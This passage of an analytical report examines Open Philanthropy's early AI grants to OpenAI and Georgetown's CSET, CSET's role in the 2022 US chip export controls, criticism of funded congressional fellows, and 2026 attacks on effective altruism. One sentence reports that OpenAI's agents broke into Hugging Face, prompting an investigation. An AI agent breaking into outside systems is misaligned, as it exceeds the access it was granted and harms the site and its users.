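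Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant doesn't confirm this. It mentioned "computing" once, in describing the subjects the center planned to cover, and did not discuss the cost of training or the chip industry. The center was more explicit in an early mission statement, where it promised to spend its first two years on AI and "advanced computing". LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, reproduces the statement. The center's early reports on AI chips, chip exports and the chip workforce fit that promise.

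The funder's public interest in chips came later. In late 2020 Muehlhauser listed studies of the semiconductor supply chain, including one by the center's Saif Khan, among the work he suspected had slightly improved the odds of a good outcome. This shows that he valued the research once he had seen it, but not that he recommended $55 million to get it. The simplest reading is that the center's own staff chose the subject.

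### How a forecast could decide the allocation

An invented example shows how much a forecast could matter. Suppose a funder can pay for a lab seat, for advice to governments or for research, and that each dollar produces the following amounts of good, depending on how AI develops:

| Grant | Small team | Few labs | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab seat | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Government advice | 1 | 5 | 10 |
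| Research | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The lab seat is useless if a small team elsewhere makes the breakthrough, and valuable if a few labs are in charge. Advice is most useful in a state programme but still helps when governments regulate labs. Research helps a little in every case. The funder multiplies an option's value in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. If the funder assigns a 20% chance to a small team, 60% to a few labs and 20% to a state programme, the lab seat scores (0.2 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 6.4.

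| Probabilities (small team / few labs / state) | Lab seat | Government advice | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 60% / 20% | **6.4** | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 2.2 | 2.7 | **3.0** |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 5.0 | **7.1** | 3.0 |

Each kind of grant ranks first under one of these forecasts, and a small change in the forecast can alter the ranking. If the funder starts from the first row and moves ten percentage points from the labs to a state programme, advice ranks first, by 5.7 to 5.6. Nobody could defend a forecast of this kind to within ten points, and staff might have shifted that far between 2017 and 2019 without noticing or writing it down.

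The ranking can also change while the forecast stays the same. If an unusually good leader became available and made government advice worth a quarter more in every future, the score for government advice under the first forecast would rise from 5.2 to 6.5, just ahead of the lab seat. An outsider who saw only the grants could not tell whether the funder had changed its forecast or found such a leader.

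The payoffs are at least as uncertain as the probabilities. If the lab seat had a 25% chance of doing 10 units of harm rather than 10 units of good in the few-labs future, its payoff there would fall to 5 and its score under the first forecast to 3.4. It would then score lower than advice, even if the funder had correctly predicted who would build AI. This is sign uncertainty again, and it suggests that Open Philanthropy needed good estimates of what a director could achieve as much as it needed a forecast.

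### Forecast, flexibility or the right person

Staff's expectations about who would build AI explain the OpenAI grant fairly well. Proposing a board seat in reply to a request for safety research money would have been odd unless staff thought the lab itself would be important. Their forecast of when AI might arrive mattered as much as their view of who would build it. Dewey described usefulness within the next 20 years as a major criterion for the whole programme, and a lab that leads the field today is much more likely to lead it in ten years than in 60.

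The same explanation works less well for Georgetown, because staff never published a forecast that favoured governments over labs. They also hadn't examined their main assumptions systematically. In April 2019, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* described a new project, led by Beckstead and still at an early stage, to identify the debatable views behind the foundation's choice of causes and study the arguments on each side. His example was the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky hoped to have thorough write-ups of one or two such beliefs by 2020, but the foundation made both of its largest AI grants before any were due.

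Perhaps staff mainly wanted grants that would be useful however AI developed. This was an official principle of the 2016 plan. Dewey's plan to build up a field of experts follows from it, as does part of the case for funding OpenAI, since staff valued the partnership for its flexibility.

This explanation is weak because it fits almost any grant. In the invented example, a cautious funder would choose research, because its worst result is better than the worst result of either alternative. Yet Open Philanthropy spent far less on research by people like Dafoe than on OpenAI or Georgetown. A defender could reply that advice to governments is also a flexible choice. If all three futures are equally likely, it averages 5.3, against 4 for the lab seat and 3 for research. That is a reasonable defence of the Georgetown grant, but it would have applied equally in 2017, so it doesn't explain why the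 think tank wasn't funded until 2019.

The availability of people and organisations explains the timing much better. Karnofsky already wanted an institution of this kind in 2016, and by 2019 Matheny was ready to run one. The center kept its funding after Matheny left, but he seems to have been the reason staff could act when they did.

Open Philanthropy's forecast of where AI would be built doesn't by itself explain why it funded OpenAI rather than DeepMind. Staff thought DeepMind fitted their criteria as well as OpenAI did, but DeepMind belonged to Google. Karnofsky said in June 2017 that the foundation had had no idea how to make a difference in industry because it couldn't make a grant to Google Brain, whereas it could make one to OpenAI.

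The smaller grants follow the same pattern. Dewey called the foundation's work on strategy "scattered and experimental" in 2017, and said it was making a few grants to see who would be productive. He couldn't identify an academic field that already contained the right people. Funding for Dafoe's research moved from Yale to Oxford when he did. Muehlhauser was in a good position to know why annual spending swung, and his explanation also supports this account.

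A broad belief and luck probably both shaped the grants. Staff believed that leading labs and governments would both matter, and they looked for opportunities on that basis. The people and organisations they happened to find then determined when they spent the money and much of how they divided it. The belief about labs mattered most in the OpenAI grant. There is little evidence that a precise forecast of who would build AI determined the balance between the three kinds of grant.

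Unpublished records could overturn this. The internal write-ups for grants included predictions with probabilities. If the estimated chance that a private lab would build transformative AI is higher in the OpenAI write-up than in the Georgetown one, the case that the forecast changed would be much stronger. The write-ups may not include such estimates, though. When someone asked Karnofsky in 2017 what the foundation predicted about such distant risks, he talked about how many people would be working on AI safety and how many good papers they would write.

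The foundation's correspondence might better show whether staff decided they wanted a Washington think tank and then looked for someone to lead it, or got the idea because Matheny was available. Their beliefs would mostly explain the grant in the first case, and chance would in the second. It would also help to know which proposals they rejected. A decision in 2017 to turn down a strong policy institute because labs mattered more would be good evidence that the forecast explains the grants, while a lack of policy proposals would support the view that the grants depended on what was available to fund.

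### Who builds the strongest systems in 2026

The expectation about labs was right. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Open Philanthropy picked out OpenAI and Google's DeepMind in 2017, based on little more than their aims, results and staff. It did not foresee Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Its argument from talent should perhaps have made it worry more that the best people would leave, since a board seat stays with the company when they do.

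The small-team scenario has not come true, although Karnofsky was right to take seriously the idea that a few general breakthroughs could be enough for very rapid progress. The transformer was one such breakthrough, and rich companies gained the most from it because they could afford to train enormous models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies rather than state programmes. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and are some months behind theirs. Governments have become much more involved in AI, as Open Philanthropy expected in 2019, and one could still take control of a leading lab.

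## What the grants changed, and the charge of undue influence

The clearest public effect of the early grants is on American trade policy. In October 2022 the US government imposed sweeping controls on advanced chip exports to China, and people who had worked at CSET, a Georgetown think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, helped design them. Admirers of Open Philanthropy can take this as proof that it prepared officials for a problem hardly anyone else was watching, while critics can see one couple's fortune steering national policy.

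### From Georgetown to the White House

Under the controls, companies needed a licence to sell China high-performance chips or the machines that make them, which the Commerce Department would normally refuse. The aim was to keep China from getting certain chips with possible military uses, running supercomputers and manufacturing advanced chips itself. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank, called this the most expansive export control action in decades.

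The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about how the policy began and changed. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-authored reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, as had Matheny. They had instructions as early as the presidential transition to start work on equipment controls, and the plan later grew to cover AI chips. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect, who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate.

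Buchanan gave a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. A small group arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Many of them had set out the theory in writing in 2019 and 2020, but getting the government to act took until late 2022. When Buchanan made a point in one meeting, a colleague replied that Professor Buchanan had the theory, but "what we're doing here is practice".

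It is therefore well documented that Open Philanthropy funded the center where these people wrote, and that they later worked on the policy. Gregory Allen, an expert at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET was one of the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through the options. The reports date from the period of the original 2019 grant, so they can't be credited to later funding.

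There is much less evidence that CSET changed what these people believed or got them their jobs. Buchanan traces his own conviction to two things he could have read about at any university: research on "scaling laws", which showed that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

### Whether the controls would have come anyway

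The first Trump administration had already begun restricting China's access to technology. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a blacklist of foreign firms that need a licence to buy American technology. Suppliers got round this by arguing that goods made abroad weren't American exports. In 2020 officials responded with the foreign direct product rule, which gives the American government authority over goods made anywhere with American inputs or know-how. This allowed them to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. They also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines.

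The National Security Commission on AI was reaching the same conclusion as CSET. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, recalled realising that the supply chain had a chokepoint and that Trump's officials had shown the government had the legal tools to use it. The commission recommended export controls on China in 2021. Matheny ran CSET and sat on the commission, so the two were not entirely separate influences, but he had his seat before the Georgetown grant.

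The policy also needed political backing. In *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, Ambrose (2022) named Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the controls. Biden wanted the controls to be narrow, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly, according to four people who knew of his instructions.

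Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022, China held huge military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. A former official said this made steps already under way more urgent.

The controls on chipmaking machines had so many causes that some would probably have come without CSET. CSET more plausibly contributed to the ban on AI chips, which depended on an argument about computing power that few officials knew in 2021. The ban surprised even specialists such as Doug O'Laughlin, the president of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, who said one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would not sell AI chips to China at all.

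Even a modest contribution by CSET could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that without CSET the same controls had a 60% chance of arriving on the same date, a 30% chance of arriving one year later and a 10% chance of arriving five years later. CSET would then have brought the controls forward by an average of (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 0.8 years, although it most likely made no difference to the date.

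Dated memos from the transition and from 2021 could replace these guesses. They would be most useful if they showed who first proposed adding AI chips to the plan, and whether anyone without ties to CSET was proposing the same thing. If officials in the Commerce Department or on the commission's staff had a similar draft ready, CSET deserves much less credit.

### Expertise before anyone asked for it

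The case that the grants did good depends on timing. Buchanan recalls that in 2021 and 2022 the White House was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and few people cared about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls came out, and interest in AI then surged in Washington. Someone who began studying chip supply chains only then would have been years too late to shape the first rules.

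Few others were likely to pay for that early work. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance shared the foundation's focus on transformative AI. He thought this was understandable, because the subject was speculative and beyond most organisations' planning horizons. Congress did pay for the commission, which was temporary.

Chip companies had plenty of expertise, but they also had sales to protect. A person familiar with the equipment makers' talks with the government told The Wire China that the companies had persuaded many officials to accept narrowly targeted rules, and so had kept doing a great deal of business in China. Without independent advisers, officials would have heard mostly from the firms they were trying to regulate.

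Later events offer some support for this argument. In Trump's second term the White House closed the technology directorate that had helped design the controls, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau lost at least 30% of the staff working on policy and licences. Officials then drafted major controls on chip design software without the bureau, and lifted them about two months later in a trade deal. One former official compared this to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". But the president wanted trade deals, and might have overruled the experts even if they had stayed.

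The foundation itself made modest claims. Muehlhauser's 2020 list of helpful work included Khan's research on chips, Danzig's writing on accidents, proposals for helping AI developers cooperate, studies of how to check that deep learning systems are reliable, and the Wilson Center's seminars. He chose items whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded them, so the list is not a record of what the grants achieved. He presumed that each item had helped by "only a very small amount", and that some doubt usually remained about whether it had helped at all.

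Less than two years later, Khan had helped design the biggest change in export policy in decades. Muehlhauser may have underestimated how much influence a think tank's research could have, but his doubt about whether that influence would be good still stands.

### Safer, or only further ahead

CSET's alumni can defend the controls without any predictions about superhuman AI. Buchanan said that officials justified them by what the chips could already do, such as nuclear weapons modelling and code-breaking. He also thinks that a lead in computing power gives the United States more time. Two months after the announcement, Rasser and Wolf (2022) argued in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the government had got the scope, scale and timing right, despite some flaws. Kevin Wolf was a senior fellow at CSET, so the assessment was not independent of the center.

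The obvious drawback of the 2022 export controls was a sharper rivalry between America and China. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* predicted that the controls would confirm Beijing's belief that America wanted to block China's rise, and would probably make China try harder to produce its own chips. China did retaliate, by restricting American access to critical minerals and rare earths. But the same analysis dated Beijing's belief back at least to the Huawei measures, so the 2022 controls reinforced an existing suspicion.

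This is awkward for Open Philanthropy, which funded Georgetown partly because it thought security officials cared too much about superiority. Three weeks before the controls came out, Sullivan said staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Buchanan wanted to be even more aggressive. He said a lead is worthless if the country wastes the time it gains, but he emphasised using that time to get AI into military and intelligence work quickly, which Danzig had warned could lead to accidents.

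The controls have also let many chips through. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China and sold them until the US government banned those too in 2023, and its Chinese revenue almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. The smuggling estimate Tavenner cited comes to about 225,000 advanced chips a year. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, estimated that China could make about 200,000 that year. The chips differ in power and both figures are uncertain, but smuggling may have supplied China with as many advanced chips as its own factories did.

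The export controls have probably slowed China down, since it would have had little need to smuggle so many chips if it could easily make or buy them. Wessner (2026) concluded in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. There is much less evidence on whether a delay makes AI safer.

The value of the grant depends heavily on how likely the controls were to do good. If a year of controls has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is 20 units. Bringing the controls forward by 0.8 years, as CSET did in the earlier example, would then be worth 16 units. If good and harm were equally likely, CSET's contribution would be worth nothing, however influential it was.

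Better evidence would have to come from both countries. Chinese investment plans from before and after October 2022 could show how far the controls sped up the drive for self-sufficiency. Records from American labs could show whether any used its lead to delay a release or test a system for longer. If none did, the safety argument for the controls would be much weaker.

### Paid advisers in Congress

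The most damaging press investigation came in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) described the findings in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into AI rules, and his three top lieutenants on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

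Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits cover the salaries of fellows in government, but many of Bordelon's sources called it a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar criticism of the Horizon Institute, a non-profit that placed such fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported his view that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

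The criticism is more serious when one considers the grants together. A Senate aide might have chosen a career with help from 80,000 Hours, trained on one of the foundation's scholarships, worked at CSET and then drawn a salary paid by the foundation. When the aide needed an outside expert, many of the obvious candidates would be grantees too. Even if everyone involved were sincere and competent, the senator could hear one unelected donor's view from five people and mistake it for a consensus.

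Critics also feared that these advisers would push Congress to focus on distant catastrophes instead of regulating harm that companies were already causing. A committee has limited time, and working on licences for the most powerful future models leaves less of it for problems such as biased hiring software. Licensing may even benefit the richest labs, which can best afford to comply, and Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of them.

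Lazzaro called the influence covert, which seems unfair because the foundation advertised the Technology Policy Fellowship and published the first fellows' names and placements. The sums were also small by Washington standards. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of the fellowship's first cohort. But a dollar spent on a fellow probably buys more influence than a dollar spent on lobbying, because a fellow sits in the meeting where staff decide what to do, while a lobbyist has to persuade the office from outside.

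The crowding-out claim is still unproven. A useful test would compare the bills and hearings of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that did not, before and after the fellows arrived. If work on present harms fell only in the offices with fellows, the critics would be right. If it rose along with work on catastrophic risks, the fellows may have let busy offices do more on AI.

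### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026 the Trump administration took up the subject, after several leading figures in AI had called for slower development. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted regulation which could make America less competitive. Scribner's example of the movement's money in AI was the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

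Other officials also criticised effective altruism. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to coerce the military (Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). The White House accused it in a memo of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Gold reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy (*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, 2026), and Curi and Caputo described a parallel effort to target Dario Amodei (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

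Some hostility also came from the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth. Sacks thinks the movement wants to restrain the AI industry, while Gyauch-Lewis thinks it serves the people who own that industry.

The best-documented result of these grants is a policy meant to hold China back, which fits badly with the administration's argument that the movement's ideas about safety would let China catch up. Trump himself let Nvidia resume sales of a restricted AI chip to China in August 2025, in return for 15% of the revenue. Sacks's position is more consistent. He believes America wins by selling its technology widely, and he attacked Biden's later limits on chip sales to the rest of the world for that reason. He disagrees with CSET's alumni about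 how to compete, and he could argue his side without bringing up philanthropic funding.

### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz was among the investors in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021. Karnofsky now works there, as does Chhabra, who became its head of national security policy after leaving government, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Controls that keep the best chips from Chinese rivals presumably help Anthropic, along with every other American lab. Reporters' interest is understandable, but none of this shows that anyone shaped the controls with Anthropic in mind. In October 2022 it was a young company without a famous product.

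In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) questioned whether organisations that warn about AI are as independent as they appear. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of the leading labs will then depend on what those labs are worth.

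Stan's example was Redwood Research, a safety group with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If a group like Redwood found something bad enough at Anthropic to halve the company's value, a donor with a lot of Anthropic stock would have less to give to Redwood and everyone else. Putting the shares into a charity would stop the donor from profiting personally, but the charity's budget would still rise and fall with the share price.

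A funder could reduce the problem by selling the shares, or by promising critics of the labs a fixed sum for many years. Coefficient Giving could also publish each year the size of the donors' holdings alongside its AI grants. Readers could then check whether groups it funds treat Anthropic more gently than they treat OpenAI or Google.

### Which grants the charges concern, and the replies

Most of the recent criticism is about money that Open Philanthropy spent after 2019.

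| Charge | Money concerned | Part of the 2016–2019 grants? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's staff shaped chip policy | Georgetown, $55 million | Yes |
| The foundation was too close to OpenAI | OpenAI, $30 million | Yes |
| Paid fellows advised Congress and agencies | Fellowships with placements from 2022 | No |
| The RAND Corporation influenced Biden's AI policy | Later grants | No |
| Funding depends on Anthropic's value | Grants since 2021 | No |

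Matheny went on to run RAND, a large research organisation. In October 2023 he told an internal RAND meeting that the organisation's analyses had informed new export controls and a coming White House action on AI. This is weaker evidence than the officials' accounts of the 2022 controls, because leaders often tell their staff that their work matters.

The later charges apply partly to the early grants. Several of the people now under scrutiny worked at CSET, and the early grants for career advice and training helped create the pool of people from which the fellowships later drew. But the objection to paid staff in the Senate concerns a decision that Open Philanthropy made after 2019.

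Muehlhauser gave the foundation's best answer to the charge of crowding out in 2020, before the charge was made. He wrote that much of the work the foundation funded would be on more immediate problems, and that grantees need not care about transformative AI themselves. This answers only part of the criticism, because staff would still choose among those problems by their likely effect on transformative AI. Work on harms that mattered only to people living now would need another donor.

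Defenders of effective altruism have mostly replied on behalf of the movement. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that people sometimes misunderstand its ideas because they are a little strange, and that global health has received much more money than AI for years. Open Philanthropy has also given much more to global health than to AI, but a small share of a very large fortune can still dominate a small field. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, pointed to the $1.4 billion that donors have given to charities that GiveWell assessed, and to the 340,000 lives it should save. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) answers the line about shrimp well but does not address Stretton's question about who should pay a senator's staff.

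Buchanan gives a more useful reply from the grantees' side. He and his colleagues had to persuade several departments and senior White House staff before they could enact what they had written at CSET, and he thought a decision to cut off such a large country should require that agreement. Elected and appointed officials made the final choice, and a later president changed parts of it. These are real checks on a donor's influence, though they work better when officials know where the advice came from.

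### Whether publishing the grants is enough

Critics have relied on Open Philanthropy's public grant pages because money is much easier to trace through a public database than through a company's lobbying budget. For the 2016 to 2019 grants, those pages show who was paid and roughly why.

The records contain little about what CSET's staff told officials in hundreds of private briefings, or which proposals Open Philanthropy turned down. In 2017 the foundation stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with grantees, and the promised review of the OpenAI grant has not appeared. The records show that the money went to Georgetown, but not whether CSET's advice would have been different with another donor.

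Outside experts could test this without seeing private papers. They could compare CSET's recommendations with those of think tanks the foundation did not fund, and look for cases where CSET reached conclusions the foundation would have disliked. They could also ask congressional offices whether they knew who paid their fellows and whether knowing would have changed how they used the advice. If most offices knew and didn't mind, publishing the grants would have been enough disclosure. If most didn't know, the foundation should have required fellows and think tanks to name their funder whenever they advised an official.
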